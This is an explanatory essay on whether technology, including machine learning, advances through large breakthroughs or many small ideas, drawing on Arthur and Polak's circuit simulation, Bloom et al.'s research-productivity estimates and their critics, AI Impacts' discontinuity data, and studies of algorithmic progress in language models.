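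Suppose a plant-breeding station can test 500 crosses a year. With 10 varieties, it tests all 45 possible crosses in under five weeks and then has nothing left to try. With 1,000 varieties, there are 499,500 crosses, and testing them all would take 999 years. One more variety would add 1,000 crosses to the list, but the station could still test only 500 the next year.

A new idea therefore helps most when people are short of things to try. Once they have more combinations than they can test, another idea helps only if it is better than what they would have tried anyway, makes testing cheaper, or helps them choose better what to test.

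### Simple parts before complicated ones

Some technologies can't be built until people have the right parts to combine. Arthur and Polak (2004) give the example of radio in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*. In 1912 engineers combined a vacuum tube with other existing parts to make an amplifier. The amplifier allowed them to build an oscillator, which produces a steady wave, and both helped them build a circuit that shifts a signal from one frequency to another. Engineers used these circuits to build transmitters and receivers, and broadcasting followed.

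To study this process, Arthur and Polak wrote a program that invents logic circuits, which turn inputs of 0 and 1 into outputs of 0 and 1. It usually starts with a single part, a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1. At each step, the program wires together up to 12 parts at random and compares the result with a list of useful functions, such as adding two numbers. If the new circuit comes closer to one of these functions than earlier circuits, or performs one more efficiently, the program keeps it as a part for later circuits.

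The hardest function the program built a circuit for was adding two eight-digit binary numbers. The number of possible functions with that many inputs and outputs has more than 177,000 digits, so random wiring alone would almost certainly never produce the right one. But when Arthur and Polak gave the program a short list of intermediate goals, it found a working circuit within 64,000 steps. When they removed one of those goals, a circuit called a full adder that adds three single binary digits, the program failed to find a circuit for adding even two-digit numbers in a million steps.

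In this model, an advance helps with later ones only if the program keeps it for some other reason in the meantime. The same is probably true of much real technology. Amplifiers later became useful in radar, for example, but nobody in 1912 would have paid for them for that reason.

Progress in the simulation came in bursts. Soon after the program found a circuit for OR, which gives a 1 if either input is 1, it found versions with three, four and five inputs. The search method stayed the same throughout, so the result supports Yudkowsky's suggestion that a steady search can produce gains that look sudden. A few parts were also used in a great many circuits while most were used in only a few, which resembles Hanson's guess about the scope of insights.

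The main reason for caution in generalizing from Arthur and Polak's simulation is that large adders consist of smaller adders, so solving a small problem reliably helps with a larger one. When they chose random functions as goals, the program often failed to reach them, and random functions were also little help in reaching other goals. The simulation shows how a cascade can work where problems are related as the adders are, but not how many real problems are related that way.

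### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Historical data suggest that steady growth has come to require more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated research productivity in several fields by dividing each field's rate of progress by the amount of research behind it. They measured the amount of research by dividing spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. If a field keeps improving by 5% a year while its number of researchers doubles, its research productivity has halved.

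The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The number grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity therefore halved about every ten years.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress in corn by the yield per acre. Even assuming that wages rose an extra 1% a year, which makes the increase in research look smaller, research productivity for corn fell by 5.2% or 8.9% a year between 1969 and 2009, depending on which research is counted. In medicine, the paper measures the years of life saved by lower death rates from particular diseases, and finds that research productivity for heart disease and various cancers fell by factors of between 1.2 and 25.3. For the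 US economy as a whole, it concludes that research has to double every 13 years to keep growth at the same rate.

One likely cause is that researchers have more to learn before they can contribute. The economist Benjamin Jones (2009), who is not the Jones of the Bloom study, called this the burden of knowledge.

*The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* argues that inventors respond to the growing stock of knowledge by studying longer, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams. US patent data showed all three trends.

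If this is right, earlier advances can make later ones harder even when plenty of good ideas remain. Whether they do depends partly on the form they take. A new theory that everyone in a field has to learn adds to the burden, while a tool like the Kinect lets people skip some of the training.

### What the measurements leave out

Critics have questioned what Bloom and his co-authors count as an idea. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) points out that the result for chips assumes each idea increases the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because chips were gaining transistors over a million times faster with 18 times the researchers. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* also questioned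 why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark.

The study also used different measures for different fields. Life expectancy tends to rise by a steady amount, so Bloom and his co-authors measured medical progress in additional years of life. Crop yields also rose by a roughly steady amount, but the study measured them by percentage growth.

Bloom and colleagues replied, in a response that Guzey and colleagues published with the criticism, that ideas have no natural unit. Their question was whether constant research effort can sustain exponential growth, and they doubted anyone believed that Moore's law needed no more researchers in 2005 than in 1975. If a field needs exponentially more research to improve even linearly, it would need still more to improve exponentially. This seems a good defence of their main result, but the result doesn't show that a typical discovery takes more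 work than it used to, which is how many people would understand the title "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"

Another objection is that wages are a poor measure of talent. Guzey and colleagues imagine that ten brilliant chip researchers leave for a software company, and that the chip industry replaces them with 1,000 ordinary ones, each paid a fifth as much. Research spending rises 20-fold even though ideas have not become harder to find. This could explain part of the decline in research productivity in a field that has lost its best people. It is a weaker explanation for a decline across the whole economy, because people who leave one field usually go to another.

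The objection that matters most for cascades is that new fields can replace exhausted ones. Someone who studied vacuum tubes in 1940 might have found falling research productivity and missed the coming transistor. Bloom himself has said that individual areas obviously slow down, and that the question is whether enough new ones appear.

The choice of cases may also have hidden some cascades. Bloom and his co-authors considered studying gene sequencing but left it out, partly because better chips had helped make it cheaper and they weren't sure how to combine the two kinds of research. That is a sensible reason, but leaving sequencing out removes a case in which progress in one field made progress in another easier.

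Their figures for the whole economy, which do include new fields, also show a large decline. These figures depend on total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital), the same kind of measure that David and Wright used for factories. Guzey and colleagues consider it a terrible measure of innovation. They say it implies that Italy has made no technological progress since 1970, even though income per person there has doubled.

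### How both can be true

The number of possible combinations can grow while each improvement becomes harder to find. In Charles Jones's model, every combination is a recipe of random quality, and people use only the best one they have found. After they have tried *K* recipes, the chance that the next one is the best so far is about 1 in *K*.

How much the best recipe improves depends on how common exceptional recipes are. In many familiar distributions, including the bell curve, they are extremely rare. Jones's simplest example is the exponential distribution, in which the quality of the best recipe grows only with the logarithm of *K*, the number of recipes. Going from a thousand recipes to a million only doubles the quality of the best one.

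But the number of recipes can grow very quickly. If a recipe can include or leave out each of *N* ingredients, there are 2 to the power *N* recipes. The logarithm of that number is proportional to *N*, so the quality of the best recipe is proportional to the number of ingredients. The table shows this for an exponential distribution with an average quality of 1.

| Ingredients | Recipes | Best quality, roughly | Chance that the next recipe is better |
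|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7 | 1 in a thousand |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 14 | 1 in a million |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 28 | 1 in a trillion |

If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, so does the quality of the best recipe. In the model, the number of ingredients grows because the number of researchers does. Steady growth therefore requires more and more researchers, as Bloom and his co-authors found.

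An earlier model by the economist Samuel Kortum produced steady growth without combinations by assuming that exceptional ideas are much more common. Growth in Kortum's model requires only a constant number of valuable ideas each year because the ideas are large, while in Jones's model they are small, so their number has to keep rising. Jones finds that annual numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have risen substantially. This supports his model, although companies and academics also have reasons to file and publish more that have little to do with the value of their ideas.

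The model doesn't really explain how people evaluate all the recipes. Moving from 20 ingredients to 21 adds another million recipes to evaluate, and moving from 40 to 41 adds another trillion. If the number of recipes researchers can test grew by only a fixed percentage each year, the best recipe would improve by the same amount every year, so its percentage growth would fall towards zero. To avoid this, researchers would need to become much better at ruling out bad recipes without testing them, which brings back Weitzman's limit.

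### Three kinds of breakthrough

Economists often describe research with an equation called a research production function:

d*A*/d*t* = θ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, d*A*/d*t* is how much it improves per year, and *L* is research effort. The exponent λ is the elasticity of progress with respect to effort, so 1% more effort gives about λ% more improvement. λ is less than 1 if additional researchers partly duplicate one another's work. θ covers anything else that makes research more or less efficient at every level of technology. β measures how quickly percentage gains become harder as technology improves.

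Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, θ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β). If β is 0, constant effort produces constant percentage growth. If β is between 0 and 1, a further 1% improvement gets harder as technology advances, but a further improvement of fixed size gets easier. Bloom and his co-authors put β at about 0.2 for chips, so the claims that progress gets easier and that it gets harder can both be true there. If β is above 1, improvements of a fixed size get harder too. In the version of their estimates with faster wage growth, β is 2.5 for the whole economy and between 3.8 and 6.4 for corn.

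If β were negative, progress would speed itself up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that traditional industries are far from that point, though AI that contributes to research adds another source of feedback.

When β is positive, technology can keep growing at a steady rate only if research effort keeps growing. Technology's long-run growth rate is λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. This is again the result from semi-endogenous growth theory, with λ/β as the degree of increasing returns.

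To see what different breakthroughs do, let β and λ both equal 1, and let research effort and technology each grow by 4% a year, compounded continuously. Technology starts at a level of 1. Then one of three things happens:

- A discovery makes the technology itself ten times better, so *A* rises tenfold.
- A new tool makes research ten times more efficient, so θ rises tenfold.
- A change in the way research builds on earlier work halves β to 0.5.

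| Event | Level at once | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 55 | 4% |
| *A* rises tenfold | 10 | 10.5 | 16.4 | 64 | 4% |
| θ rises tenfold | 1 | 5.9 | 65 | 537 | 4% |
| β halves | 1 | 1.6 | 17.6 | 773 | 8% |

The discovery immediately makes the technology ten times better. Afterwards, researchers improve it by the same amount each year as they would have without the discovery. That amount is now only 0.4% of the total, so growth falls to a tenth of its old rate. Research productivity, which is measured in percentage terms, falls by 90% even though researchers achieve as much as before. As research effort grows, the original jump becomes a shrinking share of the total. After a century, the technology is only about 16% better than it would have been, and in the long run it returns to its old path.

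The new tool immediately raises the technology's growth rate to 40% a year, though the technology itself takes time to improve. Growth then falls back towards 4%, leaving the technology about ten times better than it would have been without the tool. For a decade or two, this could easily look like a permanently faster rate of growth.

Halving β permanently doubles long-run growth to 8%, but the effect is slow. After ten years the technology is only about 4% better than it would have been, and it takes about 90 years to overtake the technology that benefited from the new tool. Ranking the three breakthroughs by their results in the first ten years would therefore reverse their long-run order.

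These timings depend on the assumed numbers. With a β of 0.2, as in chips, the tenfold jump would reduce growth by about 37% instead of 90%, and its benefit would fade much more slowly. The equation also can't predict what kind of breakthrough an invention will be, and one invention can be different kinds in different fields. AlphaFold 2 was a level jump in the accuracy of protein structure prediction, which left later programs less room to improve on the same test. For biologists who needed a structure before they could start work, it was a research tool.

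## How often does technology advance in large jumps?

Famous inventions are a poor guide to how often large advances happen, because few people write histories of small improvements. A better approach is to collect long records of performance and look for sudden jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) does this for 38 trends, including building height and the strength of chess programs.

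### Turning jumps into years

The researchers gathered about 90 suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching the web for graphs with sudden rises. AI Impacts (2019) acknowledges that the researchers had no formal procedure for choosing among these suggestions. They looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped and for measures with enough data.

AI Impacts converts gains into years of progress at the previous rate, as in the earlier solar still example, and then subtracts the years that passed. If a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, the gain would equal 100 years of progress, and the discontinuity would be 95 years. A field that stalls for a century and then makes up all the lost progress at once therefore has no discontinuity.

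The measured size of a jump can depend heavily on how one extends the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It came about 400 years early if one assumes that ships would have kept growing by a steady amount or a steady percentage. But British warships had been growing faster and faster, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early.

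AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it equals at least 100 years of progress, and robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke an established trend. A point can lie far above a line through sparse or noisy data without being very surprising.

### Ten events

AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years' progress. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events.

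| Year | Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
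| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | YBCO, a ceramic | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

The pyramid accounts for three of the 14 because it broke three kinds of height record. The *Great Eastern* and the 1919 flight account for two each.

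On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend. In the 12 trends that had at least one, they accounted for 38%. Some of the remaining progress also came in jumps, including jumps of 10 to 100 years and some larger ones in noisy data.

These figures are best read as rough upper bounds, because the researchers picked technologies that seemed to have jumped, and a random selection would probably contain fewer jumps. However, some of the records cover short periods and may leave out earlier jumps, which could bias the figures downward. Katja Grace's update on the project, *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), reports that large jumps were more common than she had expected, though still not very common.

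Neither of the two AI trends contained a jump of ten years' progress. The best chess program's rating rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet was also only a few years ahead of earlier progress in its image-recognition contest, but that comparison is weak because the contest was only two years old.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them look smaller in fast-moving fields. If performance doubles every year, a hundredfold improvement equals less than seven years of progress, so AI Impacts would not have counted it. The smooth AI trends could therefore include advances that most researchers would consider enormous.

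### Bigger, faster or higher, but not always more useful

Most of the jumps were in a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, and few were in how well a product did its main job.

| What the trend measured | Trends | Jumps of at least 10 years | Jumps of at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature of a product, such as a ship's size | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| A technical quantity, such as the brightness of a light source | 8 | 8 | 3 |
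| How well a product does its main job, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Everything else, including costs and the output of whole industries | 8 | 5 | 4 |

All five jumps in the last row came from estimates of book production spaced 50 or 100 years apart, so they give little evidence of how sudden the changes were.

One likely reason for the pattern is that designers can improve one feature a great deal by sacrificing others. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about four decades. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, fired shells about 25 miles into the air, compared with a previous record of about one mile. But the shells were small, the barrel wore out quickly and the gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

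The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. The cable also failed after about a month. AI Impacts traced the total capacity of transatlantic cables from 1956 to 2018 and found that it grew without any large jump.

Some very useful inventions did not cause clear jumps. Penicillin was far less unpleasant than earlier syphilis treatments, but not much more effective than those treatments were for patients who took them, and syphilis deaths were already falling quickly. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine for removing seeds from cotton, may have been 10 to 25 years ahead of its time, but American cotton production grew just as fast before it as after.

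The choice of measure can also hide an important change. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons made explosions cheaper, but cost matters much less for military strategy than the new ability of one aircraft to destroy a city.

Jumps are probably rarer in measures of overall value, because a product's value depends on many features. The evidence for this is thin, because only 14 trends are in the bottom two rows of the table and historical data on costs and benefits are often poor. For example, the book prices AI Impacts used for England before 1450 come from 32 price quotes.

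### Did progress stay faster?

If an idea makes later progress easier, progress should be faster after it, so changes in the rate of progress are more relevant here than the jumps themselves. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She described this as a quick observation that needed checking. Some of the overlap may come from the method, since a record far above the old trend is a natural place to begin a new trend.

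| Trend | Earlier rate | Faster rate | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe | Doubling every 104 years | Doubling every 43 years | At least three centuries |
| Superconducting temperature | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | About seven years at ordinary pressure |
| Land speed record | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | About a year |
| Airspeed record | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | Nine years |

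Johannes Gutenberg's press, with its reusable metal letters, greatly reduced the labour of copying a text. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* gives one estimate that the cost fell about 340-fold. Cheaper books gave more people a reason to learn to read, and the larger market then let printers reduce prices further. *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (Buringh and van Zanden, 2009), the source of AI Impacts' underlying estimates, also attributes the growth in book production after 1450 to lower prices and higher literacy.

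The printing press is a good candidate for an idea with a lasting effect on growth, but the measure counts copies of books, not improvements in how people made them. The early figures are also uncertain because Buringh and van Zanden estimated manuscript production from a sample of surviving manuscripts, with many corrections. The true change in the growth rate could therefore be larger or smaller.

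Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The highest known such temperature rose slowly after 1911, and physicists thought their best theory ruled out anything much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at 35 kelvin, and a year later they found a related one, YBCO, that worked at 93. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts that gain of 58 kelvin as equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate.

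After the discovery, researchers knew which family of materials to search, and by 1993 they had found a member that superconducted at about 133 kelvin. According to *Investigation on Record Ambient-Pressure Superconductivity via Pressure Quenching*, after that they reached significantly higher temperatures only under high pressure, such as 164 kelvin at about 300,000 times atmospheric pressure.

Dumé (2026) reports in *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature* that a group in Houston has achieved superconductivity at 151 kelvin at ordinary pressure by compressing a material and then quickly releasing the pressure. The material stays in this state for at least about three days if kept at 77 kelvin. The record at ordinary pressure has therefore risen by about half a kelvin a year since 1993, close to the rate before the breakthrough.

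The land speed record rose from 413 to 537 mph in October 1964 alone, and reached 601 mph by November 1965. AI Impacts links the faster progress to jet propulsion, although the first jet car to set a record, in 1963, was not far ahead of the old trend. Drivers could buy surplus military engines, and rival tyre companies paid for competing cars. In December 1964, the main governing body also began to recognise records set by cars whose engines did not drive the wheels.

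The land speed record took 32 years after 1965 to rise another 162 mph, and nobody has beaten the 1997 record. Jet engines came from aviation, so their use in cars is a small cascade, but they did not make each later record easier to set.

The Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, raised the official airspeed record from 822 to 1,132 mph in 1956, equal to about 19 years of progress at the earlier rate of 16 mph a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* then gives an average gain of 129 mph a year up to 1965. This seems to include the Delta 2's own jump, since the rate from its record onwards was about 103 mph a year. The record rose by only 123 mph between 1965 and 1976, when the SR-71 Blackbird set the record it still holds.

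New ideas and government money are hard to separate here. The RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2* explains that Britain was far behind in supersonic design in the late 1940s, so a ministry asked for a research aircraft to help it catch up. Fairey combined a triangular wing with a powerful engine. The size of the jump also depends on which flights counted as official records. Chuck Yeager flew a rocket plane at 891 mph in 1947, but his flight didn't count because another aircraft had carried the plane into the air. No official record passed that speed until the Delta 2's.

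In these last three cases, faster progress lasted between one and nine years. The research tool in the earlier worked example similarly raised growth for a while and then left it near its old rate. Light sources are an important exception. According to Grace, their maximum intensity had been growing by about half a percent a year, but it grew by an average of 90% a year over the 65 years after 1943. The first big gain came from explosive flashes, and the others came from increasingly intense lasers.

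### Algorithms and patents

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) provides a broader sample from computer science. It compared more than 100 algorithm families, using 57 textbooks and over 1,000 research papers. A family contains all the algorithms that solve the same problem. For example, an earlier draft of the study, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, lists 25 sorting algorithms.

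About half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved so much that people could use them in completely new ways. For problems of moderate size, 30% to 43% of families improved at least as much as computer hardware did.

One of the largest gains was in the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum. In the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 6, the answer is the last three numbers, which add up to 9. The simplest method adds up every possible run separately, which takes a number of steps proportional to *n*³ for a list of *n* numbers.

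The best method goes through the list once. For each number, it finds the largest sum of any run ending there, which is either the number alone or the number plus the largest sum found for the previous number. The largest of these sums is the answer, and the number of steps is proportional to *n*. For a million numbers, Computing Community Consortium (2024) puts the improvement at a trillion-fold, compared with about 30,000-fold from 30 years of better hardware. For ten numbers, the same calculation gives only a hundredfold.

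Even this gain came in several steps. Researchers first reduced the work from *n*³ to *n*², then to *n* log *n*, and finally to *n*. With a million numbers, the first step makes the method a million times faster, the second about 50,000 times and the third about 20 times. The first and simplest improvement therefore accounts for most of the total work saved.

The study shows that progress on algorithms is very uneven. It shows less about whether a breakthrough on one problem helps with others. Some families of algorithms may have stopped improving because they already had the best possible algorithm. The study also covers only algorithms that guarantee an exact solution, which leaves out most machine learning, where programs usually find approximate answers.

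The value of patents is very uneven too. In 2000, the economists F. M. Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff looked at eight sets of data on inventions and found that the most valuable tenth brought in 48% to 93% of the total returns. That seems to contradict Hanson's view that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances.

The two are easier to reconcile when there are many inventions. If a million patents followed the power law described earlier, with an exponent of 1.5, the best tenth (100,000 patents) would account for about 46% of the total value, but the single best patent would usually account for less than 1%. An economy can therefore depend heavily on its better ideas without depending on any one of them. In any case, returns to the owner are a poor measure of how much an invention helps other inventors.

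### AlphaGo Zero and Hanson's citation test

In October 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

Yudkowsky thought this looked much more like his side of the 2008 debate than Hanson's. The program had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and become stronger as a result. It had also improved extremely quickly, without rewriting its own code. He expected Hanson to answer that such systems were narrow and that things would change once they became general. He asked what evidence could change Hanson's mind before it was too late to matter.

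Hanson replied that one big advance should not change estimates of the distribution of advance sizes very much, just as one big earthquake does not show that earthquakes have become larger. Two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

How much one large advance should change people's views depends on what they believed before. Suppose advances as large as AlphaGo Zero happen about once every 50 years in an ordinary field and once every ten years in an unusually lumpy one. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is unusually lumpy should raise that to about 31% after seeing at least one such advance within five years, and to about 68% after seeing at least two.

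Hanson was right that one case should not overturn a confident view, but it can still shift that view noticeably. The shift should be smaller if people picked the case afterwards because it was striking. But DeepMind soon used much the same method for chess and the Japanese game shogi, which makes the method more like a general insight than a trick for Go. All three games have exact rules and a clear winner, so the programs could practise against themselves millions of times.

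In 2018 Hanson also proposed a test that would not depend on any single case. If AI research were unusually lumpy, he argued, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of its citations. Earlier research had found that citations follow almost the same distribution in most fields once one divides each paper's count by the average for its field and year. A paper with 30 citations in a field that averages 10 scores the same as one with 6 in a field that averages 2. Hanson expected recent machine learning papers to follow this distribution too, and took this as a reason to expect AI progress to be about as lumpy as progress in other fields.

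The test is useful because it could have contradicted Hanson's view, but citations may not track the size of an advance. Hanson noted that they might depend on an advance's rank within its field. In that case, the best discovery in each of two fields could get 1,000 citations and the second-best 500, even if the best was twice as important as the second-best in one field and 100 times as important in the other. Hanson thought such a pattern would be surprising, and suggested comparing the value of patents in different fields as a more direct test.

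Citation habits could also produce similar curves in very different fields. Researchers are more likely to cite a paper that many others have already cited, so a modest early lead can grow into a large one. Models based mainly on this habit and on each paper's age and appeal reproduce the observed pattern quite well. If the habit is similar across fields, their curves will be similar even if the underlying advances differ.

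*Lumpiness*, a wiki page on Hanson's use of the term, points out that citations are very unequal in every field, so AI might not have to be *unusually* lumpy for one advance to matter enormously. This is a fair objection to using the citation data to rule out a large jump. The data are still relevant to how often people should expect one, since a typical field goes a long time between its largest advances.

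### Small steps across a threshold

*Lumpiness* also points out that a jump in performance does not require a large insight. Researchers might need many small ones, most of which make little visible difference until the last one is in place.

One reader made the same point to Hanson with the example of the first nuclear bomb. Researchers had to produce enough uranium or plutonium, learn how to bring it together quickly and solve many other problems. No step alone produced an explosion, but together they produced one equivalent to about 22,000 tons of TNT. The threshold is partly physical, because a chain reaction dies out unless there is enough material to sustain it.

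Grace lists other things that made the jump larger: a new source of energy, a sudden and massive increase in spending, and scientists understanding the possibility only when it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Its materials were so scarce that building a series of crude, useless bombs first would have made little sense.

Lasers also had an enormous physical advantage over earlier light sources, but researchers improved them step by step. The first one, in 1960, was cheap enough to build without a practical purpose, and it had little immediate use. A large physical advantage is therefore more likely to produce a sudden practical change when early versions are too expensive to build just to learn from them.

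Thresholds can also turn steady progress in one technology into a jump in a broader measure. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 mph, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But early aeroplanes could not fly the 1,600 miles or so required. Their speed and range both kept improving, and when one first crossed nonstop in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

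Missiles had an even sharper threshold. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must start fast enough to reach a distant target. Grace calculates that the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. Aircraft in the 1950s were far slower, so the first missile able to cross the ocean was bound to break the speed record by a large margin.

Someone who followed the speed and range of aeroplanes and rockets could have seen both jumps coming, though the records for crossing the Atlantic gave no warning of either. Forecasting a jump this way requires knowing which components matter and roughly where the threshold is. Engineers knew the width of the Atlantic, but before 1939 nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need, or whether a bomb was possible.

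## Has machine learning advanced through a few breakthroughs or many small ones?

The smooth trends in chess and image recognition don't show how much of AI's progress came from large ideas, because better ideas and bigger computers both raise performance. Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. Researchers call the arithmetic this takes training compute, and it has grown about fourfold a year in notable models. They have to separate the effect of this growth from the effect of better ideas before they can judge whether the ideas were a few breakthroughs or many small improvements.

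### Measuring an idea by the compute it saves

Researchers usually measure an improvement in training methods by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the computation needed to reach the same performance. If an old method needs 600 units of compute to reach a certain score and a new method needs 200, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. A team that used 600 units with the new method would get the performance the old method would reach with 1,800, provided that the gain is the same at the larger scale.

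If two improvements don't interfere with each other, their gains multiply, so a threefold gain and a twofold gain together make a sixfold one. Researchers therefore usually compare contributions on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, if one idea brings a 100-fold gain and another a tenfold gain, the first accounts for two thirds of the total, because multiplying by 100 is the same as multiplying by ten twice.

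These studies usually measure performance by loss, which is lower when a model better predicts the next piece of text in documents it hasn't seen.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted an equation to results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which loss falls as models get more parameters and training text. The equation also lets each parameter and word of text become more useful every year, and the rate of that change is their estimate of progress in methods. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, though the conference version of the paper gives a range of 2 to 22 months.

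An eight-month halving time from 2014 to 2023 implies a gain of about 22,000-fold, though later papers often date the same figure from 2012. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same 2014 to 2023 period, so better methods accounted for a little over 40% of the combined improvement on a logarithmic scale.

The equation assumes steady progress, so the steady halving time it produces can't show whether ideas arrived at a steady rate. Ho and colleagues separately estimated the contribution of one idea, the Transformer of 2017, which uses a mechanism called attention to compare the words in a passage directly with one another. They put its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with a range of 3.3 to 46. The central estimate is about a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of ordinary progress, so most of the gain would have come from other innovations.

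They also warned that their data did not directly show a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, added that laboratories differ in skill as well as budget. If the most skilled ones also train the largest models, the equation attributes some of the gains from skill to compute, and so underestimates progress in methods. If skilled teams tend to use less compute, it overestimates that progress. Anson Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, conceded that this could be a devastating rebuttal of his own paper, and that the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

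### Putting the old parts back

Experiments can avoid this problem because the researchers choose the compute themselves. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) began with ablations. They took a small modern Transformer, swapped in one older component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
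|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A newer rule for adjusting parameters (AdamW) | 1.67 |
| A better way of encoding word order | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function, which shapes each artificial neuron's output | 1.17 |
| A newer schedule for the size of the adjustments | Less than 1.05 |

Even these modest figures overstate what the components do together. The separate gains from the changes made to the Transformer since 2017 multiply to 3.55-fold, but when Gundlach and colleagues reverted all the changes at once, the difference was only 1.33-fold. They compare reverting a single change to putting the engine of a Ford Model T into a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in the original car, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

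The whole step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer gave a 7.9-fold saving at this small scale. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is an older kind of network that goes through a text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. Including other people's estimates for three improvements that are hard to test on small models brings the total to about 76-fold, roughly 290 times less than 22,000-fold.

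### Gains that grow with compute

A scale-dependent improvement gives a larger compute-equivalent gain as the amount of computation used increases. Such an improvement could account for the missing gains.

| Performance | Compute with old method | Compute with new method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| High | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

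Someone who compares the two methods on small models sees no benefit. Suppose companies adopt the new method anyway and increase their compute tenfold a year, from 10 units to 100 and then to 1,000. After two years they have models that would have needed 100 times as much compute with the old method. A statistician who looks only at dates and performance would find that methods improved tenfold a year, although nobody had a new idea during those two years.

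The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to have grown with compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained both architectures at many sizes and compared their avoidable loss, which excludes the part no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. By their fitted curves, every tenfold increase in compute cut the avoidable loss by about 14% for LSTMs and 19% for Transformers. Because this difference compounds, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the curves to the compute of leading models in 2017 gives a ratio of about 77.

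By contrast, as compute grew, Transformers with the changes made since 2017 improved at almost the same rate as old-style ones. If that pattern holds, the gains from those changes will remain small at any scale.

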